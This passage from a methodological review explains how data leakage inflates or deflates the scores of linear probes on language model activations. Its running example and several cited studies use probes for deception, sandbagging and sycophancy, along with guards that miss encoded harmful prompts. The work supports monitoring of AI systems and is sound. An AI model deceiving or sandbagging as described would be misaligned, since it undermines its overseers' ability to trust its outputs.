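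At s = 1, the leak makes a clearly detectable property look undetectable. An ordinary random split can be worse. In five-fold cross-validation by row, about 80% of test rows have their twin in training. Most training rows still belong to complete pairs, whose shared parts cancel, which leaves less noise to mask the twins' effect. With 100 training rows and no real signal, the AUROC is about 0.04.

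In a transfer matrix, this leak lowers the diagonal scores but does not affect transfer scores on new items. A probe can then appear to work better in a new condition than in the one it was trained on.

### Below-chance scores in two studies

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen trained probes on 852 activations from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the answer in a passage so that the passage contradicts what the model has memorised. Each example has one version with the conflict and one without. The two accuracies quoted in the first section, 0.244 with a row-wise split and 0.56 with a split by example, come from layer 8. Reversing the predictions of the probe from the row-wise split would have given an accuracy of 0.756, so a researcher could have concluded that layer 8 has a strong but inverted signal, when it has hardly any.

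Yen warns against using accuracy under a leaky split to choose a layer. That accuracy falls when the signal is weak, but also when the layer holds a lot of detail about the individual question. Suppose one layer has s = 1 and D = 100 and another has s = 0.8 and D = 20, with 100 training rows for each. They would score 0.92 and 0.87 on new pairs, but 0.50 and 0.75 with twins in training, so the researcher would pick the weaker layer. In Yen's study, the row-wise split happened to select a good layer, layer 20, which also had about the highest accuracy, 0.88, under the clean split.

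An early version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) drew a wrong conclusion from a leaked score. The study used pairs of conversations that differ only in the last reply, and a person had preferred one of the two replies. One probe labelled each reply separately as chosen or rejected. Its data had been split by row, which left 74% of the test replies with their partner in training, and its accuracy was 21.75%. Another probe, which read the difference between the two replies, reached 84.5%. Kirin concluded that the model represents preference as a comparison between replies and not as a property of each one.

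Both numbers came from the same mistake, which was splitting matched examples between training and test. For the difference probe, each pair supplied two rows, the difference Δ with a positive label and its mirror image −Δ with a negative one. Multiplying either row by its label gives Δ, so training on one amounts to training on the other. Splitting matched examples with opposite labels therefore raises the score if their activations are also opposite, and lowers it if their activations are similar. With a split by pair, the difference probe fell to 61.5% and the single-reply probe rose to 54.9%. When Kirin used both probes to rank the same pairs, their scores were only 0.7 points apart, and the paper withdrew its evidence for a comparison. There is no record of the method used to shorten long conversations for the original probes, so the split may not fully explain these changes.

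### Gains and losses that cancel

Some datasets contain both related rows with the same label and related rows with different labels. Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, studied this in a different task, predicting the type of the next turn in a dialogue, such as a question or a statement. They deliberately put the preceding labelled turn from the test dialogue into the training data. Copying that turn's label gives a correct prediction if the next turn has the same type and a wrong one if the type changes.

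On recorded meetings, this raised the log score of the correct type by 0.221 when the type stayed the same and lowered it by 0.072 when the type changed. The type stays the same in 23.2% of cases, so the two effects nearly cancel in an average over all turns (0.232 × 0.221 − 0.768 × 0.072 ≈ −0.004).

The same can happen in a probe dataset with several honest and several deceptive answers to each question. The previous section recommended comparing row-wise with grouped scores, but two leaks that offset each other can also produce a small difference. Kirin recommends counting the pairs that have one member in training and the other in test. This count does not depend on scores and must be zero.

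### Splitting by pair

Researchers prevent this leak by giving both members of a pair the same number and splitting the data by that number. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that separate short-term from long-term answers to the same question. With 80% of the pairs in training and 20% in test, accuracy reached 99.2% at the best layer. The paper's stated reason for the split is that a probe could use the shared question text as a shortcut. Because the two answers have opposite labels, that shortcut would have been more likely to lower the score than raise it, but splitting by pair prevents the leak in either case.

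Bajwa and Poesio also kept pairs together when they chose layers by five-fold cross-validation. Of 32 layers, they selected layer 12 for deception, layer 20 for high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). Their high-stakes pairs share a situation but not its wording, so a search for duplicate text would not find them, and whoever built the dataset has to supply the pair numbers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* adds a check in code that no question has answers in both the training and test sets.

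Researchers can also adapt the label-swapping test from the previous section by swapping the two labels within a randomly chosen half of the pairs. The two examples in each pair still have opposite labels, so a probe will usually score below 0.5 on a leaky split and will score about 0.5 on a clean one.

### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Splitting by pair also keeps the two classes equally large in every training set. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on a single row and trains on all the others, does not. If a share μ of N rows is positive, removing row j with label y_j (1 or 0) leaves a training set whose average label is

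(μN − y_j) / (N − 1)

When one row is held out from 50 positive and 50 negative rows, the average training label is 49/99 = 0.495 if that row is positive and 50/99 = 0.505 if it is negative, so the average determines the held-out label. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) demonstrated this with a predictor that ignores the features and returns the negative of the training average. It gives every positive row −0.495 and every negative row −0.505, so its AUROC is exactly 1 on random data.

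Ordinary classifiers usually err in the opposite direction. When they find little signal, they predict close to the training average, which is lower for positive test rows than for negative ones. On random data, where a fair test would give 0.5, logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23. Random forests and nearest neighbours both averaged 0.48.

The bias also affects the choice of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. A strong penalty keeps predictions near the training average. Austin, Pe'er and Korem's 2024 preprint of the same title reports AUROCs of 0 on random data for all strongly regularised models. Leave-one-out scores are therefore biased towards penalties that are too weak.

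Holding out one trial at a time does not solve the problem. In one condition of the running example, removing a deceptive negotiation leaves 490 deceptive rows out of 990 (0.495), and removing an honest one leaves 500 (0.505), the same shares as before. Researchers also cannot calculate an AUROC within each fold, because a fold with one trial contains only one class.

Austin and colleagues propose removing one more row from the training data, chosen at random from the class opposite to the test row's. In the example with 100 rows, every training set then has 49 rows of each class. The negative-average predictor's score falls to 0.5, and the score of logistic regression on random data no longer differs reliably from 0.5. For trials of equal length, the equivalent is to remove a whole trial of the opposite class. Austin and colleagues advise against the seemingly simpler method of subtracting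 the training average from the predictions afterwards, because such corrections can inflate the scores of some classifiers.

Across 49 public datasets, rebalancing raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. The change was much smaller for published medical models that already worked well, for example from 0.817 to 0.833 in predicting complications of a cancer treatment. As with the other leaks, the distortion is largest when the signal is weak.

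### When a below-chance score is real

Neuroimaging researchers have also had trouble with accuracies systematically below chance. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) attributes one case to a mismatch between design and analysis. The experimenters had balanced the dataset as a whole, but the split into training and test data ignored that balance. Splitting matched pairs creates the same mismatch, as does leave-one-out cross-validation. When a below-chance score comes from one of these errors, it should rise to at least about 0.5 once the researchers hold out whole pairs and keep the class balance constant. But some datasets produce below-chance scores for many classifiers no matter how researchers split them, a property known as antilearning.

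A score can also fall below chance because the relation between activations and labels is reversed in another condition. For example, some roleplay probes had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging. Each was trained once, only on roleplay dialogues, and then scored all the sandbagging responses. No test row had a matched example in training, and the training balance was the same for every test row, so holding out pairs would not change the scores. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so random variation is not a plausible explanation either.

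Such a reversal can occur even if the model's representation of deception is not reversed. The roleplay data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned stylistic features that go with opposite labels in the two datasets. An arbitrary direction can also score far below 0.5 on a small dataset, as Yen found with random directions.

The AUROC of about 0.28 for probes trained on expectation-inverted lying has a clearer cause. True statements count as lies in that condition, so a probe trained on it will tend to classify ordinary true statements as lies and false ones as true. Shared items are unlikely to explain the reversal, because the statements in that condition came from an older dataset, while Ying and colleagues built most of their ordinary truth data with a language model. If the same statements had appeared in both conditions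 with opposite labels, the probe could have scored below chance just by memorising their labels.

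## The same items in the training condition and the test condition

In a transfer test, researchers usually hold out only the condition. In the running example, conditions A and B have no trials in common, so a check for shared trials finds none. But if a probe is trained on all of A, its training data already includes the label of every negotiation it will score in B.

This item overlap inflates the transfer score when items keep their labels across conditions. Negotiation 17 is still about a used boat in condition B, so its activations there resemble its activations in A. A probe that has learned to associate boats with "deceptive" will classify it correctly in both, even if the model represents deception differently in the two conditions or doesn't represent it at all.

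Researchers have a good reason to reuse items. If A and B contained different negotiations, the score could drop simply because the negotiations in B were harder. Shared items rule out this explanation, so the dataset should keep them, but the split between training and test data has to change.

### Transfer from memory alone

We can calculate the size of the effect with the simple probe from the earlier sections, the label-weighted sum of the training vectors. As before, the labels y_i are coin tosses and the vectors have variance 1 in each of D directions. Each of the N items now yields one vector per condition, u_i in A and v_i in B, and each entry of v_i has correlation c with the corresponding entry of u_i.

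The probe trained in A gives item i in B the score

w·v_i = y_i(u_i·v_i) + Σ_{j≠i} y_j(u_j·v_i)

The product u_i·v_i adds up D terms with mean c, so scores centre on +cD for positive items and −cD for negative ones. The other N − 1 terms have mean zero and variance D each. The AUROC formula for normal scores then gives

AUROC ≈ Φ(2cD / √(2(N − 1)D)) = Φ(√2·c·√(D/(N − 1)))

For c = 0.5 and D = N = 100, this is Φ(0.711) = 0.76. A study could therefore report a transfer AUROC of 0.76 for a property assigned by coin toss.

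The formula gives the expected results in two special cases. When c = 1, the vectors in A and B are identical and the result is 0.92, the same as for rows from a training trial. When c = 0, nothing about the item carries over and the result is 0.5. The formula ignores the variation in u_i·v_i and the dependence between the two scores in each comparison. If the entries are normally distributed, the difference between a positive and a negative item's score has a variance of exactly 2D(N + 2c²). Using this variance replaces N − 1 = 99 with N + 2c² = 100.5, and the AUROC is still 0.76.

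In the running example, each negotiation supplies ten training rows per condition, so some of the noise averages out. If turns from the same trial correlate at 0.6 and turns from the same item in different conditions correlate at 0.5, the AUROC is about 0.81.

If both conditions contain the same real signal of strength s, the memorised part is added to it:

AUROC ≈ Φ(√2·(s² + cD/N) / √(s² + D/N))

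With s = 0.5 and the other values as before, the transfer AUROC is 0.62 on new items and 0.83 on items from the training data.

The correlation c will differ between pairs of conditions, which can create a false pattern in the transfer matrix. With no real signal, two conditions with similar instructions and c = 0.75 would have a transfer AUROC of 0.86, while two dissimilar ones with c = 0.25 would have 0.64. Researchers could easily mistake this for evidence that the model's concept of deception carries over better to similar situations than to dissimilar ones.

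### One probe scored on seen and unseen items

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, measured how much of a transfer score came from memorisation. They studied two content guards, language models that classify a prompt as safe or unsafe. They used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, each in a plain version and 19 encoded versions. To see whether a guard still represented the harmful content after encoding, they trained a logistic regression on the guard's activations for the plain prompts and tested it on encoded ones. Every item kept its label, because encoding does not change whether a prompt is harmful.

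In the original analysis, the probe was trained on all 200 plain prompts and scored encoded versions of the same 200. The highest transfer AUROC among the results that had passed the other checks was 0.985. The researchers then added an item-level holdout:

1. Shuffle the harmful and the benign prompts separately and split each group in half.
2. Train the probe on the plain versions of one half.
3. Score the encoded versions of the other half, which are unseen items.
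4. With the same probe, score the encoded versions of the half used in training, which are seen items.

They repeated this with 200 random splits and averaged the results. On unseen items, the AUROC of 0.985 fell to 0.845.

That fall of 0.14 could reflect the loss of memorised items, the loss of half the training data, or both. The fourth step separates these explanations by comparing seen and unseen scores from the same trained probe on the same encoding. The scores differ only in whether the plain versions of the test prompts were in the training data, so the gap between them measures item memory at a fixed training size.

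For seven combinations of guard and encoding, this difference was between 0.147 and 0.238. The combination that originally scored 0.985 is one of the seven, so its probes must have averaged at least 0.99 on seen items despite having half the training data. The formula above explains how this can happen. With fewer training items, each one has more influence on the probe's direction, which can raise the probe's score on those items. For s = 1, c = 0.5 and D = 100, reducing N from 200 to 100 raises the AUROC on seen items from 0.926 to 0.933 and lowers it on unseen items from 0.876 to 0.841.

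The holdout also changed Zhang and colleagues' main finding, the number of harmful prompts that the guard let through even though the probe could read their content. For one encoding, this count fell on unseen items from 17 to 8 per 100 for one guard and from 23 to 7 for the other. Across the six combinations in the final results, item memory explained 97% to 123% of the fall. A figure above 100% means that the smaller training set had slightly increased the count on seen items.

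For encodings that the guard's base model could not decode at all, the leakage was −0.011 to 0.048. If the model cannot recover the prompt, the original and encoded versions have little in common for a probe to recognise, so c is close to zero. The researchers had used these encodings as controls, to set a minimum AUROC that any result had to exceed. Under the holdout, this minimum changed by at most 0.020, while the results they would otherwise have reported fell by 0.04 to 0.20. Controls of this kind cannot reveal item memory, because item memory is weakest in those conditions.

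An ordinary permutation test does not reveal this leakage either. If researchers shuffle the labels of the encoded prompts but keep the trained probe, the shuffled labels no longer match the memorised ones, so the shuffled scores centre on 0.5 and a score that comes from memory looks highly significant. The label-swapping test described earlier for trials does reveal the leakage if researchers swap each chosen item's label in every condition and then retrain the probe. Item memory will then keep the average transfer AUROC above 0.5.

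The holdout also has a small flaw. Each harmful prompt has a benign counterpart on the same topic, but the researchers shuffled the two groups separately, so about half of the unseen prompts had their counterpart in the training data with the opposite label. This tends to lower a score, so the figure of 0.845 may be slightly too low. The comparison of seen with unseen prompts should be less affected, because as many seen as unseen prompts had a counterpart in the training data.

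### Holding out items and conditions together

To test a probe on new items in a new condition, researchers need a crossed split, which holds out both at once. In the running example, they would assign the 100 negotiations to five folds and use the same assignment in all four conditions. They would train a probe on condition A without the first fold, test it on the first fold in A, B, C and D, and repeat for every fold and training condition. Each probe then has 80 training items, and every cell of the matrix covers the same 100 test items. This takes 20 fits, compared with 24 for the usual procedure, which cross-validates the diagonal and then refits four probes on all the items for the transfer tests.

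*CamSpokenNLI* (Ebika, 2026) used shared folds of this kind for 114 short inference problems, each written in both Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, a mix of French, English and Pidgin. A fine-tuned language model, rather than a probe, classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, so chance accuracy was 33.3%. Ebika also deliberately introduced leakage in a second version, which trained the model on all 114 problems in one variety and tested it on the same 114 in the other.

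| Test variety | Trained on the same variety, new items | Trained on the other variety, new items | Trained on the other variety, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camfranglais | 46.2% | 40.1% | 63.7% |
| Cameroon Pidgin | 44.7% | 45.6% | 60.5% |

When the training and test items overlapped, a model trained on the other variety appeared to do much better than one trained on the test variety. The overlapping training set was also about a quarter larger, so Ebika does not attribute the whole gain to leakage, but it would be surprising if 23 extra problems added 15 to 24 points. A search for duplicate text would not have found the overlap, because the two versions of a problem's first sentence share only about 8% of their words on average.

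A crossed split leaves more data unused when the probe trains on several conditions, because each test item has to be removed from all of them. In the running example, holding out one condition and a fifth of the negotiations leaves 240 of the 400 trials for training and 20 for testing, with the other 140 unused in that round. *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, has a similar loss of data. It trains each model on 70% of the essays and four of six scoring rubrics, which is 47% of all combinations, and tests it on other essays with the remaining two rubrics. It rotates the rubrics so that each is eventually tested as a new one.

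The stricter split can reverse a conclusion. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested whether their scores also showed when the model obeyed a deceptive instruction. The data were game episodes presented with five different wordings of the instructions. At the final layer, a row-wise split gave a weak positive result for obedience (AUROC 0.736), while a split in which both the test episodes and the wordings were new gave a negative one (0.365). Jayabahu warns that the training size, the choice of wordings and the mix of test rows also changed, so the difference of 0.37 does not measure leakage alone.

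### What counts as the same item

Shared folds work only if researchers know which rows come from the same item, and those rows may look nothing alike. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) built a set of stories in Chinese and English and asked language models how responsible or blameworthy a character was. They trained probes on five properties of the character's situation, such as whether the action was intentional or the outcome foreseeable. A story and its translation describe the same events, so a probe trained on one could use what it learned to classify the other. The researchers avoided this by training and testing separately in each language.

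For the stories they wrote themselves, they held out whole types of scenario rather than single stories. The stories come from 11 templates covering eight types, including traffic accidents, food allergies and military strikes. In each of eight folds, they trained the probe on seven types and tested it on the remaining one. The company scenario has three versions with different relations between the characters, and all three stay in the same fold. A probe therefore cannot succeed by recognising a setting from its training data.

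In the three larger models that Yu and colleagues probed, balanced accuracy approached 90% for intention and obligation, where chance is 50%. This figure also includes stories adapted from online posts, which the researchers split at random into ten folds. Each story has one question about responsibility and one about blame, both about the same character. Unless the probes for the two questions were trained separately, the random split could put the same story in both the training and the test data.

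The study did not test whether a probe transfers from Chinese to English. In such a test, separating the languages would not be enough, because a probe trained on all the Chinese stories would be tested on the same events in English. The researchers would also have to leave the tested scenario type out of the Chinese training data.

Researchers who decode language from brain recordings have made the same mistake when splitting data by participant instead of by condition. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, cites studies that held out whole participants for testing but still had the test sentences in the training data, because other participants had read or heard them.

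The shared item can also be a model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret, then trained probes to identify the word from a copy's activations. Accuracy was almost perfect across several kinds of prompt. However, activations from the same copies appeared in both training and test folds, and each copy had only one secret word, so a probe could succeed by recognising the copy. They therefore claim only that fine-tuning leaves a reliable trace that correlates with the word. There were four copies for each word, so a stricter test could train the probe on three and test it on the fourth.

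### How leakage changes the gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between a diagonal score and an off-diagonal one, so it changes whenever leakage affects one more than the other. In the following invented example, D = N = 100 and s = 1 in both conditions. The model represents deception somewhat differently in each, so the two signal directions have a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees). An item's vectors in the two conditions again correlate at 0.5. The formulas above then give these AUROCs, with s² in the numerator halved for transfer:

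| Invented example: where leakage occurs | Diagonal | Off-diagonal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Only on the diagonal | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Only off the diagonal | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| In both | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 |

Splitting by row within each condition, while testing transfer on new items, almost doubles the gap between within-condition and transfer scores. If the folds within each condition are clean but the conditions share items, the gap disappears, which falsely suggests perfect transfer. Careful researchers can easily make this second error, because grouping rows by trial prevents leakage within a condition but not in a transfer test that uses every item. If both tests leak, both scores are far too high. The gap is almost right with these numbers, but the errors would not cancel with another value of c.

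A transfer score above the within-condition score is a good reason to look for shared items. Zhang and colleagues cross-validated a probe on the plain prompts alone and got 0.935, at the layer and token where transfer had reached 0.985. They read such a result as a sign that the probe is carrying item identity, but there can be other causes. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested probes on 272 ordered pairs of languages, and two transfer scores exceeded the highest within-language accuracy. Each test set had about 120 examples, which gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a few high scores could be due to chance.

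### Unequal training sets

The gap can be wrong even without leakage if the diagonal and off-diagonal probes have different amounts of training data. With s = 1 and D = 100, as calculated earlier, five-fold cross-validation on 100 items gives an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained on all of them. Researchers often train transfer probes on all the items, which makes transfer look slightly better than it is.

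The bias is larger when the conditions differ in size. In this example, a probe trained on 1,000 items from another condition would reach 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the target condition's own probe. This gap is not evidence of a difference in how the model represents the concept, since the signal is the same in both conditions.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give a real example of a matrix with unequal training sets. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning on 25 tasks and inserted them into runs where the model had to answer immediately. The probes predicted which activations would lead to the correct answer. The researchers trained each probe on four fifths of a task's questions to test it within that task, then refitted it on all of them to test it on other tasks. For Llama 3.1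 8B, the mean AUROC was 0.84 within tasks, 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. The transfer probes had the larger training sets, so the imbalance cannot explain why they scored lower and, if anything, makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

In the study of encoded prompts, the imbalance is reversed. The score of 0.935 on plain prompts comes from five-fold cross-validation, which trains each probe on 160 prompts, while the transfer score of 0.845 on unseen items comes from probes trained on 100. The researchers attribute the difference of 0.09 to the encoding, but part of it may come from the smaller training set. In the simple model with s = 1 and D = 100, going from 160 to 100 items lowers the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.84 even when the condition stays the same.

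Shared folds also solve this problem when every condition contains the same items, because each probe in a row of the matrix is used for both the diagonal and the transfer tests. When conditions differ in size, researchers can draw the same number of training items from each. This discards data from the larger conditions and lowers their scores, but differences between cells no longer depend on how much data each condition had. The language study likewise kept the training size fixed for all its transfer tests.

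## Layers, scaling and settings chosen with the help of test data

Grouped and crossed splits keep test rows, and rows related to them, out of training. Test data can still influence a probe if researchers use it to choose settings, such as which layer to read or how strongly to penalise large weights. If they try 32 layers and report the best test score, they have used the test labels to choose the layer, and the reported score is usually too high even when the folds for every layer are clean.

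### Test labels and test inputs

Some choices draw on the labels of the test rows. Others draw only on the test inputs, which are the activations without their labels.

| Choice | How test data gets in | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | keeping the layer with the best test score | test labels |
| Token pooling (last token, average or maximum) | keeping the version with the best test score | test labels |
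| Regularisation | keeping the penalty with the best test score | test labels |
| Feature scaling | computing means and standard deviations on all rows | test inputs |
| Principal components | computing the components on all rows | test inputs |
| Number of components | keeping the number with the best test score | test labels |
| Selection of single entries | ranking entries by their relation to the label in all rows | test labels |
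| Decision threshold | placing the cut-off where test accuracy is highest | test labels |
| Sign of the direction | reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC | test labels |

Using test inputs usually does less harm than using test labels, because the inputs alone don't reveal which rows are deceptive. It can even be legitimate. For example, a company that monitors a deployed model has plenty of activations but lacks labels for them, and it may rescale its probe with those activations.

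Choosing the threshold on test data inflates accuracy. Suppose a probe gives meaningless scores to 50 deceptive and 50 honest items. If the researchers choose the threshold that works best on those same items, they will get about 56% accuracy on average.

### The best of 32 layers

Suppose that all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.80 and that each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. That is roughly the sampling error for 100 positive and 100 negative items. The largest of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.07 on average, so the best layer is expected to score

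0.80 + 2.07 × 0.03 = 0.862

The best-scoring layer's score is about 0.06 too high, even though all the layers are equally good. This excess depends less on the number of layers than on the size of the test set. It is 0.04 for 8 layers and 0.07 for 80. With 50 test items per class, as in the running example, the error is about 0.044 and the best score among 32 layers is 0.09 too high.

The errors of real layers are correlated, because each layer builds on the one before and researchers test all of them on the same items. If the correlation is r for every pair of layers, the error common to all layers does not affect which one scores highest. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √(1 − r), so the excess falls to 0.044 for r = 0.5 and to 0.020 for r = 0.9. The excess also shrinks when one layer is clearly better than the others, because that layer would score highest on any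 test set.

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured the effect on networks pretrained on brain recordings. They fitted a logistic regression at every internal stage of six models, testing pretrained and untrained versions of each on three benchmarks, for 36 combinations. For each combination, they compared the highest test score with the test score of the stage that did best on validation data, which is set aside for choosing settings. The difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191, though these figures combine AUROC and accuracy.

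This difference can never be negative, and it includes a real loss whenever the stage chosen using the validation data is inferior, so it tends to overstate how far the peak lies above the best stage's true performance. The effect on the conclusions is easier to interpret. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate stage chosen using the test data seemed better than the output stage, but one chosen using the validation data was worse than the output stage by more than 0.01. For one model on an Alzheimer's disease benchmark whose test set came from only four people, an advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. In 11 combinations, an intermediate stage kept its advantage, which was as large as 0.202.

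Choosing on validation data is fair, but the choice is not always stable. For another model on the Alzheimer's benchmark, Jeon and colleagues chose different stages in two runs because the validation scores were nearly tied. The apparent benefit of pretraining was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

The differences were smaller for language models in *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, November 2026), a study of 16 models. The probes predicted properties such as the last letter of a word from 12 layers per model, with three folds grouped by word. For each test fold, the researchers chose the layer using the other two folds. Accuracy with the best layer overall was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than with the layers chosen this way, depending on the task.

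With 800 examples per task, an accuracy of 0.8 has a sampling error of about 0.014, and the best of 12 equally accurate and independent layers would on average score 0.023 above its true accuracy. The measured values are lower than 0.023, as expected for correlated layers. But the held-out choice of layer was not completely independent of the test data, because the layer for fold 1 was chosen using scores on folds 2 and 3, and the probes that produced those scores had fold 1 in their training data. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and did not run a fully nested version.

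### Nested cross-validation step by step

Nested cross-validation closes this gap by choosing the settings in an inner cross-validation and measuring the result in an outer one. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to test whether a model's activations at the end of a programming task predict whether the code it is about to write will work. The data had one row for each of 444 tasks, and the inner cross-validation chose among 40 combinations of eight Qwen3-4B layers and five strengths of the penalty on large weights.

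1. Set aside a random fifth of the tasks, about 89, as the outer test set, with the same share of successes as in the full data.
2. Divide the remaining 355 tasks into five inner folds.
3. For each of the 40 combinations, train on four inner folds and score the fifth, rotate until every inner fold has been scored, and average.
4. Take the combination with the highest average and refit the probe on all 355 tasks.
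5. Score the outer test set once.
6. Repeat everything with 50 different outer splits and average the 50 test scores.

Di Cicco uses only the training rows to compute the scaling and the principal components, and to estimate the linear effect of prompt length, which is then removed from every entry of the activations. Each outer split takes 200 inner fits and one refit, so the whole procedure takes 10,050 fits. This is practical because the language model runs only once per task.

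The mean AUROC was 0.881. This score describes the whole procedure rather than any one layer, since the inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8 and other layers in the rest. The layers' cross-validated scores ranged from 0.873 to 0.878, so even a careless choice of layer would have made little difference here. To obtain a single final probe, a researcher would run the inner selection once more on all 444 tasks and report the nested score as an estimate of the probe's performance.

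Di Cicco did not need grouped folds, because each task supplied one row. In the running example, both loops have to split by item. The outer loop holds out 20 negotiations, and the inner loop repeatedly divides the other 80 into 64 for training and 16 for validation. If the inner loop split by row instead, the outer score would still be valid, but the inner loop would favour layers that identify negotiations well over layers that represent deception.

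### Scaling, principal components and selected entries

Most probe pipelines first standardise each entry of the activations. If the means and standard deviations are computed on all rows, the test inputs influence the scaling. For a probe that has already been trained, a different mean shifts all test scores equally, which does not affect the AUROC. A different standard deviation changes the relative influence of the entries, which can change the ranking of the test examples and therefore the AUROC. Test inputs also influence the scaling in transfer studies when researchers standardise each condition by its own statistics, which assumes that a batch of unlabelled target data is available.

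Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared leaky and clean workflows on up to 2,047 datasets of ordinary tables, with the same five folds for both. These are the average changes in AUROC for the leaks closest to the choices in a probe study:

| Leak | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scaling computed on all rows | 0.000 |
| Principal components computed on all rows | 0.001 |
| Scaling, encoding and components, all computed on all rows | −0.007 |
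| Features selected on all rows, in datasets with fewer features than rows | 0.001 |
| Features selected on all rows, in datasets with more than one feature per ten rows | 0.018 |
| Training stopped when the test score was best | 0.008 |
| Best of 10 configurations, chosen on test data | 0.040 |

Scaling leakage is negligible in typical tables, despite its prominence in textbooks. But the typical dataset in the survey had 1,901 rows and 18 features, and Roth expects the bias to grow with the ratio of features to rows, which is about 0.01 there. A probe dataset with 100 items and 5,000 entries per activation has a ratio of 50. The survey included no dataset with a ratio close to that, so probe researchers cannot assume that their scaling is harmless. Fitting the scaler and the components only on the training data in each fold prevents the leakage and takes a few lines of code.

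Selecting features by their relation to the label is riskier, because it uses the test labels. Suppose a researcher ranks 5,000 entries that have nothing to do with deception by their AUROC on all 100 items. The AUROC of each entry varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058. If the entries are independent, the largest deviation among them is about 3.85 times that, so the top-ranked entry will seem to reach 0.72. Splitting the items afterwards does not help, because all of them were already used to choose the entry. In Roth's survey, individual effects reached 0.10 among the datasets with many features.

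### How the types of leakage compare

The difference of 0.040 for the best of 10 configurations includes a real advantage, because the clean workflow picked a configuration at random and good configurations perform better than average ones. Roth attributes about 90% of the difference to noise at the typical dataset size, assuming that the gain from picking the best of 10 random seeds is pure noise. But the difference was still 0.035 in 94 datasets large enough to test with 100,000 rows, where noise is tiny. Real differences between configurations may therefore account for more of the 0.040 than Roth estimates.

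The workflows seem to differ in other ways too. With a single configuration there is nothing to choose, so the difference should be zero, but Roth measured −0.021. In a related experiment on picking the best algorithm, the gain was 0.013 with one, five or eleven candidates. Roth attributes the lack of growth to correlated errors, which are also why 32 layers inflate a score less than 32 independent draws would. However, correlated errors cannot explain a gain with only one candidate.

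The ranking also depends on how much test data leaks. Copying 10% of the test rows into the training data raised the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.026 in classifiers that memorise easily. That is less than the gain from choosing configurations, but a row-wise split in a probe study can inflate the score by more than 0.4.

The effects of leaks also overlap. When Roth combined four leaks, their joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 92% of datasets. Researchers therefore cannot divide an inflated score uniquely among its causes. In an invented example, a clean workflow scores 0.60, leak A alone raises the score to 0.80, leak B alone raises it to 0.75, and both together raise it to 0.85. If researchers add A first, A accounts for 0.20 of the increase and B for 0.05. If they add B first, A accounts for 0.10 and B for 0.15.

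Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, divides a real gap in this way. The task was to predict three-year survival of ovarian cancer from the activity of 2,000 genes in 2,015 samples from 14 studies. A guarded workflow scored 0.610 and a deliberately leaky one 0.810. Korkmaz changed one thing at a time:

| Step | AUROC after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded workflow: whole studies held out, best 100 genes selected in each training fold | 0.610 | |
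| Use all 2,000 genes | 0.682 | +0.072 |
| Split the samples at random instead of by study | 0.717 | +0.035 |
| Add three leaky features, including a noisy copy of the outcome | 0.810 | +0.093 |

The gain of 0.072 arose because the classifier did better when it set the weights for all the genes itself, which is not leakage. The split and the leaky features account for only 0.128 of the 0.200 gap, and Korkmaz notes that another order of steps would have given different shares. Researchers have to check what else differs between two pipelines before blaming a gap on leakage.

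### Settings for a condition that is supposed to be new

In a transfer study, researchers also have to decide whether to tune settings on the source or the target condition. Tuning on the source keeps the target unseen, but the chosen settings may suit only the source. Using target scores instead may give settings that suit the target, which is then no longer unseen.

The data used to choose a layer can determine whether probes show weak or nearly perfect transfer. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen also tested the conflict probe described earlier on biographies in which one year had been altered. A model split the biographies into single claims, and the probe had to separate 108 claims that restored the original year from 62 that copied the altered one. Layer 20 had higher source accuracy than layer 28 (0.88 against 0.82), but on the target its AUROC was 0.63, compared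 with 0.98 for layer 28.

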